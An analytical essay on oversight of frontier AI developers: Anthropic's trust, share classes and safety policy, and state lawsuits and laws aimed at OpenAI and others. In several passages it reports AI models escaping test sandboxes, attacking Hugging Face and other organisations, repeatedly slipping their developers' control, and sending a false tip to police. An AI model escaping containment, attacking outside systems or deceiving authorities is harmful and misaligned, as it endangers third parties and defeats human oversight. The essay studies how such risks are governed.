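In 2021, the year the company was founded, Anthropic's first investors agreed to a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which was to elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic redesigned the committee as a trust. After a funding round in spring 2023, it created Class T stock, which only the trust holds and which carries the right to elect and remove certain directors.

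The trust began with one of five board seats and was to gain a second and a third as time passed and the company raised money. Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The company said it was delaying this because it regarded the trust as an experiment that might need correcting and thought a young company worked better with fewer people to consult. The same funding round gave investors a board seat of their own.

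In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, which gave its appointees a majority of the board about a year before the deadline. For nearly three years before that, while Anthropic grew from a start-up into one of the leading developers, the trust's appointees could not have outvoted the other directors.

The trust was also slow to replace its own members. Jason Matheny, who runs the research organisation RAND, left in December 2023, and Christiano left the following April. The trustees did not fill either place until June 2025, when they chose Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist. In January 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined as two more founding trustees left, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. That left three trustees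 in a body designed for five. If the trust decides by simple majority, two trustees could then have chosen most of Anthropic's directors.

### The listing and the five classes of stock

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, amended it on 2 November, and sold shares at $83 each. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides the company's common stock into five classes, which gives most of the votes to people who do not own most of the company.

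| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The LTBT | Electing and removing the Class T directors | None |
| F | The co-founders, through the Founder LLC | General stockholder matters, with 50.1% of the votes | None |
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | General stockholder matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
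| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Class A shares give investors a claim on Anthropic's profits but very little say in the company, as Anthropic warns in its prospectus. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it also warns that its public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, reducing near-term returns. That warning should help a cautious board if a stockholder complains that the directors held back a profitable model, because Anthropic disclosed that possibility before he bought his shares.

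KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because the trust elects most of its directors. Controlled companies are exempt from the rule that keeps executives off the nominations and governance committee, and Anthropic uses this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on that committee. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, most of Anthropic's directors are independent, as are all members of its audit and pay committees.

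The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, but KSL mentions no such power for Anthropic's. A committee of two can still ask for test results, question the staff who produced them and raise concerns with the full board. The board could also vote to give the committee the power to halt a release.

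### The founders' 50.1%

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, owns about 2% of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* attributes that figure, at second hand, to an unnamed person close to Anthropic. The prospectus supports it, listing about 245 million shares for him out of roughly 13 billion at the offer price. With one vote per share, the founders would have held a small minority of the votes when the company listed.

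The Class F share always carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues. The co-founders control it through the Founder LLC, where each continuing founder has one vote, so four of the seven can direct the whole 50.1%. If Dario Amodei wanted to replace a director and only two co-founders agreed with him, the other four would cast the Class F votes against him.

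This differs from Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg can defeat the board with his own votes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that the seven have stayed together since they left OpenAI. Their unity has probably helped Anthropic, but it makes the four-vote requirement a weaker check on Amodei than it looks. Several of them, including his sister, are senior executives, and they have agreed on large questions for years.

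The founders' votes decide who fills the three board seats that the trust does not. The founders cannot use the Class F share to elect or remove the trust's directors, who hold the Class T seats. So if those directors voted to stop a release, the founders could not vote in a new board, as Zuckerberg could.

The Class F share will disappear once most of the founders have left. Public investors can then choose the directors outside the trust's control, but only a few at a time, because the prospectus provides for staggered three-year terms from that point. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and the trust to take over when enough of them have left. The trust's independence may therefore matter most when none of its designers is still in charge.

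### How the trustees could stop a model

If Anthropic planned to release a model in three weeks and the trustees came to believe it was too dangerous, they could not order anyone to stop. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in December 2023 that the trust could not dismiss the chief executive, the president or any other employee, even after it had gained its full powers (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*).

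The trustees would start by talking to the four Class T directors. If the four agreed, they could call a board meeting, vote to delay the release, and dismiss Dario Amodei if he defied them. If Dario and Daniela Amodei, who also sit on the board, and the remaining director favoured the release, the vote would be four to three for delay.

If one of the four hesitated, the trustees could remove her and appoint somebody else, but this would take time. The replacement would have to study the evidence before voting, since directors must inform themselves. The trustees could not tell the new director how to vote. Like the other directors, she would owe her duties to the company and have to balance stockholders' money against the public benefit. The trustees could choose a person whose judgement they trust, but they might not find one who was free, qualified and convinced within three weeks.

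One of the four seats may also be less secure than the others. thezvi calls it "trickier", and the cover of the prospectus states only that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors. An exception for even one seat would leave the trust able to rely on only three of the seven directors, which would give it influence over the board but not control.

The trustees' power to appoint and replace directors suits slow problems better than urgent ones, because a dangerous model can be released before the next board meeting. Anthropic designed the trust for slow problems, writing in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. The trust was meant to give the company's leaders reasons to test future models for catastrophic risks, and to protect those models from hostile governments, instead of putting speed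 first. Trustees can do this by appointing directors who will ask about testing and security at every meeting and replacing those who don't.

The arrangement is better at protecting directors who have already decided to be careful. An ordinary company's directors may fear that stockholders will vote them out for refusing a profitable release. Anthropic's four Class T directors answer to trustees who gain nothing from such a release, and no investor can remove them.

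The four directors would have the same protection if they wanted to go ahead and Amodei did not. They could order a release over his objection, and the founders could not vote them out. Investors could lobby for such an order, but they would have to persuade directors who need the trustees' support to keep their seats. Investors at most companies have an easier way to overrule a cautious chief executive.

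### Who can change or abolish the trust

A power to elect directors is only as strong as the rules that protect it. Morley and colleagues listed the ways to change the trust's powers in 2023:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board.
- A large enough majority of stockholders could act without the trustees.

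The time limit on agreements between trustees and directors makes sense because trustees who had chosen most of the board could otherwise have used it to expand their own powers. The designers called the last route a failsafe for stockholders against the trustees, and the majority it required was to rise as the trust gained board seats.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 forum post, argued that the trust might be unable to do anything stockholders disliked, because they could use the failsafe to overrule or abolish it. It added that outsiders could not judge the danger while the terms stayed unpublished. Trustees who believe they would lose their powers for blocking a profitable model may decide not to block it, so a trust can lose its independence without any vote.

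Fortune reports that Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic the better model because of its failsafe, which lets a supermajority of investors end the trust. They fear guardians who wreck a company for the sake of its mission, and a stockholder vote gives investors a way to prevent that. The disagreement is about whether it would be worse for trustees to ruin investors needlessly or for investors to remove trustees who are right about a danger. The second mistake could be worse because the harm from a dangerous model may have no limit, unlike investors' losses.

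### Counting the votes

An 85% threshold for overriding the trust circulated before Anthropic filed its prospectus. It came from the old structure, which had no Class F share, and there is no good reason to assume it still applies. KSL, Financial Express and NDTV Profit all describe the new structure without giving the threshold. Readers can still work out who would matter in such a vote, because that depends more on how the votes are divided than on the exact threshold.

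At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, which implies roughly 13.3 billion shares. *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range* (Dina, 2026) puts Amazon and Google's combined stake at more than a quarter, and thezvi notes that both get non-voting Class N stock. That leaves perhaps 10 billion voting Class A shares. The prospectus credits the seven founders with a total of 1.7 billion shares, or about 17% of the 10 billion. The percentage may be slightly high because the founders' total includes some options and shares they have not yet received.

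All the Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the votes on general matters, so the founders' 17% is worth about 8.5 points. With the 50.1% from Class F, they have nearly 59%. If a vote on the trust counted like any other general matter, the founders would need this much help to override the trustees:

| Threshold | Extra votes the founders would need | Share of all other votes |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 8 points | About 20% |
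| 75% | 16 points | About 40% |
| 85% | 26 points | About 64% |

Everyone except the founders would together have about 41% of the votes, less than a bare majority, so outside investors could not abolish the trust on their own at any of these thresholds. That removes much of the danger that the 2024 forum post described, but also much of what Fried and Reiter admired, because investors could not use the failsafe without the founders' permission.

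The result changes if the Class F share does not count in such a vote. If a change then needed 85% of the Class A votes, the founders' 17% would be just enough to block it, though that estimate is too rough to be sure. If it needed 75%, the other investors could pass it without the founders.

thezvi reads the prospectus as giving the power to somebody else. On his account, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The Class E stock makes this plausible. It has no financial value and votes only on certain limited matters, and Anthropic would have had little reason to create it unless it wanted the employees' agreement for something important. But the cover of the prospectus does not name those matters, and the press accounts of Class E repeat the same general description. His reading fits what Anthropic has stated on the cover, which falls short of confirming it.

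Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares that employees have pledged to charity, according to thezvi. If he is right, an employee who had pledged 90,000 shares would have about nine times the votes of one who had pledged 10,000. This would favour people with less to gain personally from a quick release, though they would still have a reason to care about the share price, because their charities will receive more if it rises.

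Such a vote would let Anthropic's founders and staff do by legal procedure what OpenAI's staff did in November 2023 by threatening to leave. Trustees would at least know in advance whom they had to persuade, whereas OpenAI's directors found out over a weekend. But the founders run the company, and the trust exists partly to restrain the people who run it. A check they can remove with their own employees' help is much weaker than one they can remove only with an outsider's consent.

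The filing also covers what happens if the Class T stock ceases to exist or passes to someone who does not share the mission. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. They would keep the duty to balance interests but would no longer answer to disinterested trustees.

### Who decides under the Responsible Scaling Policy

The trust's legal powers concern directors, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* governs decisions about individual models. Before February 2026, that policy left the decision to deploy a model to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. They had to tell the board and the trust their decision before acting on it, but they didn't need approval from either body.

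GovAI explains that the current version requires both the board and the trust to approve when Anthropic's case for proceeding rests partly on marginal risk. The trust otherwise has no veto. Suppose a model could help a novice make a weapon, but two rivals already sell models that are nearly as helpful. Anthropic might argue that its own release would add very little danger. If the trustees rejected that argument, the model would have to wait.

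The exception applies only if the executives rely on marginal risk. If they conclude instead that the safeguards make the model safe enough in absolute terms, they do not need approval, so an executive who expected the trustees to object would have a reason to argue that way. The trustees can guard against this to some extent, because Anthropic must brief them regularly and they can ask for an outside review of its risk reports. Such a review might find that the safeguards were weaker than the executives claimed.

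In other cases, the board and the trust are told about decisions but do not have to approve them. The directors can still intervene, regardless of the policy. A company policy is also less binding than a charter. An agreement with California requires OpenAI to keep its committee's power to halt releases, but Anthropic gave its trust the veto over marginal-risk cases in a policy it describes as voluntary and can rewrite.

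### How Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause

Anthropic rewrote that document on 24 February 2026. In earlier versions, its best-known promise was that the company would pause if it could not make its models safe enough. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical blog post, says this promise was replaced with regular risk reports, outside expert review in certain cases, and a roadmap of safety goals that the company calls ambitious but nonbinding.

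Under the previous version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. If Anthropic followed this procedure, the directors approved the end of the pledge after hearing the trustees' opinion. The trustees could not have blocked it, even if they had all opposed it. Anthropic made the revision about two months before the trustees' appointees became a majority of the board.

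If the trustees had disliked the change enough, they could have replaced the directors they had already chosen. But they would have had to do so before the vote, and a trust with three members was unlikely to make replacing directors its first use of real power. The episode shows that a right to be consulted gives trustees a chance to persuade, but no further power if persuasion fails.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* suggests that money weakened the policy. It notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month, at a valuation of $380 billion, and that each earlier weakening had also come at a higher valuation. SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after the October 2024 revision, and to 1.7 a year later. The scores are useful evidence that the policy had been getting vaguer for some time. The timing is weaker evidence that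 money was the motive, because Anthropic's valuation rose so steadily that almost any change would have come at a higher one.

The revision also affects future boards. A director who wanted to stop a model could once have cited the company's promise to pause, and the executives would have had to explain why it did not apply. She now has to persuade her colleagues without relying on that promise, and they can answer that less careful rivals will carry on.

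### What the trustees know about AI

Christiano had by far the most technical knowledge of AI safety among the five original trustees, and he left after less than a year. His successors came from national security and law. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust, made his career in global health. thezvi concludes that the trust still looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body.

The criticism has some force, because trustees choose directors and may choose badly if they cannot tell a good safety researcher from one who only sounds convincing. They also have to decide whether a claim about marginal risk is sound, which requires understanding what Anthropic's model and its rivals' models can do. Neither member of the board's safety and risk committee is a specialist in AI safety, whereas OpenAI's committee includes both Kolter and Christiano.

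In the trust's defence, its main task is to judge people and institutions. Cuéllar has been a judge and helped lead California's working group on the most advanced AI models, so he has thought about the rules their developers should follow. Narasimhan runs a business that cannot sell a drug until a regulator accepts the evidence that it is safe. A director used to that standard may be less impressed than a technologist by a model that has passed only its developer's own tests. Trustees can also hire specialists more easily than they can hire somebody willing to say no to a chief executive.

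It is unclear whether the trustees have ever said no to a model. Kolter gave a sworn account of two delays at OpenAI, but there is no obvious equivalent at Anthropic, where the trust's public record consists mostly of appointments. The trustees may have changed decisions in private, and any influence they had through the directors would be hard to see. But on the available evidence, the claim that the trust makes Anthropic's releases safer rests on the trust's design rather than on anything it is known to have stopped.

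### Whether the events of 2023 could happen at Anthropic

Around Thanksgiving 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, he told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was planning the trust, was less sure and told TheWrap that she could see it happening.

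Hadfield was right about the law. Four directors can dismiss Amodei, although the trustees cannot, and the structure does not require the directors to give notice or publish their reasons. Israel had a better point about the directors' duties. Unlike OpenAI's board in 2023, Anthropic's directors must give stockholders' interests some weight, which makes a decision that ruins the company much harder to justify.

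If Anthropic's board dismissed Amodei, it would be in a stronger position than OpenAI's was. OpenAI's directors had nobody above them to turn to when the staff and investors revolted. Anthropic's majority of four could turn to the trustees, who could publicly support their decision and who alone can ordinarily remove them. The six remaining founders could replace the other three directors, but the replacements would still be outvoted four to three. The founders would need to override the trust itself, and if thezvi is right, they would seek the votes from employees.

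Anthropic's staff would have less reason to worry about money than OpenAI's did in 2023. Unlike OpenAI's shares then, Anthropic's trade every day, and employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading. Most of their wealth would still fall with the share price if the founders left. The founders could also take many researchers with them, as they did when they left OpenAI.

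Microsoft made the revolt at OpenAI possible by offering everyone a job. Amazon and Google could make a similar offer to Anthropic's staff. Each held more than $100 billion of Anthropic's stock at the offer price, so hiring the staff away would damage its own investment, but Microsoft's offer would have damaged its investment in OpenAI too. Anthropic is less dependent on any one supplier than OpenAI was. thezvi lists commitments to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, whether or not Anthropic uses it all. If one of them threatened a board that had stopped a release, the directors could turn to the other two, although moving such large workloads would take time.

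The same contracts put pressure on any director who wants to wait. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was just under $17 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion, which would not quite cover those payments, let alone salaries. The company planned for further growth, and it needs new models to achieve it.

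Anthropic can afford to delay a release for now. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected about $79 billion more from the public offering, which together come to three times what it owes over the next year. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems are safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The four Class T directors can hold him to that promise if he changes his mind. That will be easier while the company has enough cash to cover years of payments than if it comes to depend on the next release to meet them.

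## Who outside the company can enforce a board's safety duties

If Anthropic's directors let Amodei break his promise to take as long as safety requires, hardly anyone outside the company could sue them. OpenAI's directors are more exposed to outside enforcement because a nonprofit controls the company and state attorneys general supervise nonprofits. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. His consumer protection and public nuisance claims don't depend on the safety promises he had negotiated with the company a year earlier.

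### How an attorney general supervises a charity

Stockholders can sue when a company's directors neglect their duties, but a charity has no stockholders. Its intended beneficiaries usually cannot sue either, and OpenAI's are all of humanity. By law, the state's attorney general enforces the directors' duties instead. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* explains that California's attorney general can investigate a charity's transactions and enforce the purpose for which it holds its assets. This authority covers a charity incorporated in another state, as OpenAI's was, if it built up its assets and does most of its work in California. Delaware's attorney general also has authority because OpenAI incorporated there.

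A court that finds a serious breach of duty can order a charity's directors to stop the conduct or restore the charity's assets, and it can sometimes remove the directors. But the attorney general has to prove the breach, and directors who studied a model's risks in good faith and misjudged them have probably not committed one.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives Bonta some ways to monitor OpenAI without suing. Members of one of the Foundation's board committees must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior members of OpenAI PBC every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI must also give his office timely information about its operations.

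The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, a material cut in its own rights over OpenAI PBC (such as its right to appoint the board), or a move of either headquarters out of California. A notice sent at six o'clock on a Friday evening counts as filed on Monday. A notice that omits a material fact does not count as filed, so the 21 days do not begin. Bonta can hire experts to examine the plan and charge their reasonable costs to the Foundation. He cannot block the plan by refusing his consent, so he would have to persuade a judge of the San Francisco Superior Court, which hears disputes under the agreement.

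None of the four events that require 21 days' notice is a safety decision. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to warn Bonta before it releases a dangerous model or tell him promptly when one escapes from a test. It also sets no fine for a breach. A judge could order OpenAI to comply, but any further remedy would have to come from the general law. Only the two parties can rely on the terms, so campaigners who spot a breach can do little more than report it to Bonta.

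Still, OpenAI cannot end the agreement without Bonta's written consent. He also reserved all his rights, so he can sue over matters the memorandum covers. His decision not to oppose the restructuring depended on OpenAI having given him every material fact. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked him to revisit the deal because of evidence from the Musk trial. If that evidence showed that OpenAI had withheld a material fact, Bonta could argue that he was no longer bound to accept the restructuring. Unwinding it would be harder, since investors have put billions of dollars into the new company.

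An attorney general also has to decide whether a case is worth bringing, and in California he has reasons to hesitate. Bonta's announcement of the 2025 agreement listed OpenAI's promise to stay in the state alongside its safety promises (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the industry attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. An elected official will notice such figures, although they did not stop Bonta from suing.

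### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI PBC, with room to add others later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in an environment they could break out of, and missed or ignored signs of their escape.

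Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models in secure sandboxes and monitored them closely. Bonta alleges those assurances were misleading and that the company did not follow its own policies. He also claims the testing is a public nuisance, meaning it endangers a community or a large number of people. The International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) summarises his argument that unsafe testing does too little good for society to justify the danger to companies, government bodies and people online.

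According to a new figure in the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents were cyberattacks. Bonta says that OpenAI would not describe them in detail and answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If he is right, the meetings and information-sharing promised in the memorandum had not given him what he needed. His allegation also casts doubt on how much the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) knew, since a company that withholds details from a state investigator may not volunteer them to part-time directors. But a company facing a lawsuit has reasons to be guarded with the state that do not apply to its own board.

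Bonta wants court orders changing how OpenAI tests its models, the return of money it gained unfairly, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. An order on testing could matter more than either sum, because it would restrict conduct that the company's directors had failed to restrict.

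OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and its cooperation with Bonta's office. Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations during tests, which supports his point about the rest of the industry. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September he was examining Anthropic too. But a company can still be liable for a nuisance when its competitors cause one as well. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

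Bonta writes in his introduction that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety "time and again". This claim comes close to accusing its directors of breaking the mission-only rule, which bars them from considering stockholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions. But the introduction does not mention the rule, the memorandum or the SSC, and the complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute.

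Bonta probably made this choice because the directors' motives would be hard to prove, whereas he can compare OpenAI's public assurances with what happened in its tests. The drawback is that a judge could decide the whole case without saying whether the directors or the SSC did their jobs. Since the Foundation is a defendant, Bonta's lawyers can still ask for the committee's minutes if they can show that these are relevant.

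### What other states have done

Other attorneys general have mostly used consumer law too. The Florida Attorney General sued the Foundation, OpenAI PBC and Altman in June 2026 under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The Associated Press counted at least eight states with suits over harm to ChatGPT's users, including children. Naming the Foundation in such a case puts some pressure on its directors, but the court considers how the product affected customers.

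After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of attorneys general demanded that OpenAI stop the tests until it could show it could run them safely. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they also told the company to protect employees who report harmful conduct from retaliation. Such a letter has no legal force of its own, but a subpoena does. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena that August for all documents relevant to possible breaches of consumer law.

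Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* mentions that Republican attorneys general wrote to Altman in May, demanding answers about the status of OpenAI's nonprofit. California and Delaware remain best placed to pursue the question.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission as a private citizen. He had given the nonprofit about $38 million in its early years, and argued that he did so on the understanding that it would remain a charity working for the public. He sued in state court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June, and sued again in federal court in August. The claims that reached trial were breach of charitable trust (using donated assets for a purpose other than the one promised) and unjust enrichment. He also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. He asked the court to remove Altman and to direct more than $100 billion in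 gains to OpenAI's nonprofit.

OpenAI regarded the lawsuit as an attempt by Musk, the owner of its competitor xAI, to damage the company. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) accused him of making a sham takeover bid to disrupt its plans, and asked the court to order him to stop. His claims could be correct whatever his motives, but the case illustrates a difficulty with private enforcement. Few people can afford to fight a company like OpenAI through a trial, and those who can often have interests of their own.

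OpenAI also argued that Musk lacked standing, the legal right to sue. The law usually leaves disputes over how a charity pursues its mission to the attorney general, unless a donor has kept some special right over the gift. If every donor could sue, the charity might spend its donations on lawyers. Musk had tried to bring Bonta into the federal case, but Bonta asked to be dismissed, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). He cited the Eleventh Amendment, which generally protects states from being sued in federal court. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, still let Musk's own claims go to trial.

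On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, because he knew or should have known of the alleged wrongs more than three years earlier. The judge, who had the final decision, accepted the finding at once, so Musk lost. He said he would appeal.

The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, but it showed that a large donor can get such a claim before a jury, which is more than most charity lawyers would have expected. The time limit for suing is a serious obstacle when an organization departs from its mission gradually, because a donor has little evidence at the first worrying change, and the deadline may pass before a clear pattern emerges. Musk's suit benefited the public more through its evidence than its result, since it produced the sworn accounts of the 2023 dismissal and of the SSC's two requests for delay.

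A dissenting director might have a better chance than a donor. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), California's Supreme Court let a minority of a charity's trustees sue the majority for abandoning its purpose. The court reasoned that trustees know what is going on inside a charity, while a busy attorney general may not hear of every abuse. If the OpenAI Foundation's board stripped the SSC of its veto, Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano could cite that case. OpenAI would probably reply that Delaware law governs relations between its directors. A director who sued would also have to keep working with the people she was suing, or give up her seat and her access to information.

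### Who can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation

Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law limits who can sue to enforce the balancing duty of directors at public benefit corporations such as OpenAI PBC and Anthropic. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%.

The listing rule greatly reduces the stake a stockholder needs. OpenAI PBC is not yet listed, and at its restructuring valuation of $500 billion, a 2% stake was worth $10 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft each hold far more than that, but few other stockholders are likely to hold that much. Anthropic listed in November 2026, and at the offer price of $83, a stockholder needed only about 24,000 shares. A group of stockholders worried about safety could realistically pool that many.

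Stockholders who sued would still face the ordinary obstacles to suing on a company's behalf, and the law treats informed directors generously. If the stockholders won, the court might order the board to reconsider a decision. Stockholders are also an odd choice to enforce a duty that exists partly to protect other people from them. A stockholder who thought the directors were too cautious could use the same section of the law to complain that they had given profit too little weight.

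Section 367 restricts suits about how directors balance competing interests, but OpenAI PBC's directors are supposed to consider only the mission on safety questions. A stockholder with a small holding could therefore argue that the 2% minimum does not apply to a suit enforcing this mission-only rule, though the argument is untested. The most natural plaintiff would be the Foundation, which easily meets the threshold and has a charitable duty to protect the mission. But nearly all its directors also sit on OpenAI PBC's board, so they would have to vote to sue themselves.

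Members of the public cannot sue under section 367. Delaware's legislators wanted to let directors consider outsiders' interests without being sued by every outsider who felt neglected. That is understandable, because almost any decision by a large company disappoints someone. But this rule also leaves the people who would suffer most from a catastrophe with no way to challenge the directors beforehand.

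Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is even harder for outsiders to hold to its purpose. Under its terms, the company and certain long-standing stockholders can enforce it, and because it is not a charity, an attorney general does not ordinarily supervise it. If the trustees ignored safety, California Attorney General Rob Bonta could not sue them as he could sue the OpenAI Foundation's directors. He could still sue Anthropic for misleading customers or endangering the public.

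Anthropic's listing also lets people who bought its shares sue under federal securities law if the registration statement contained a material falsehood, and the directors can be personally liable. Investors could have a claim if Anthropic had misdescribed how its board and trust oversee safety and the share price fell when the truth came out, but they would recover only their own losses.

### What the public can do

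People hurt by a product can sue the company that made it. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school mass shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. The prospect of such lawsuits may encourage a board to be careful. But they come after the harm, and a developer can pay no more than it is worth, even if the damage is greater.

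The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued several AI developers on 12 November 2026, four days before Bonta sued. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies as defendants. It lists incidents at several developers, including a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. One of the groups' lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, had helped to assess OpenAI's compliance with the memorandum. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want the court to halt further development.

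Since 2004, private plaintiffs under California's Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. In 2023, the state's Supreme Court held that a campaign group may meet this requirement if it had to divert staff time to counter the practice. The groups may therefore have standing to sue. A judge seems much less likely to halt the work of five companies under a general consumer statute, though narrower orders on testing seem more plausible. Either kind of order would be directed at the companies, and the case would not establish whether their directors had neglected a duty.

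### Laws that reach the board

Newer AI laws avoid some of these problems because they set duties that an official can check. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can seek its penalties, which go up to $1 million for each violation. That is 0.2% of the revenue from a $500 million release, so the penalty alone would not deter a company determined to go ahead.

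SB 53 requires large developers to give staff who work on catastrophic risk a way to report dangers anonymously. Developers must share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report does not see it. Under the law, a warning like the one an OpenAI employee gave a director in a hallway in 2022 should reach the whole board in writing.

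The directors do not have to act on what they read, but a written warning makes it harder for them to claim later that nobody told them. The law's weak point is that the company writes its own safety framework. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026) argues that OpenAI's framework for SB 53 is weaker than its *Preparedness Framework* because it leaves out the promise to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level. OpenAI can therefore break that promise without violating the framework that the state enforces.

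New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California's law, the act does not specify who on a board must approve a release. A company whose framework leaves those decisions to executives could therefore comply with both laws without telling its directors about a new model before its release.

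Illinois has added a requirement for outside audits. An auditor can tell directors whether employees are following the company's safety procedures. OpenAI's board had no independent way to find this out in 2023. But an auditor usually compares a company's conduct with its written rules, so a developer with undemanding rules can pass easily.

The White House has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord calling for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Of these measures, the accord is the only one that asks for a committee of directors and the only one without legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. Mark Zuckerberg's votes decide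 who sits on Meta's board, so he could comply fully with the accord and still choose every member of the committee.

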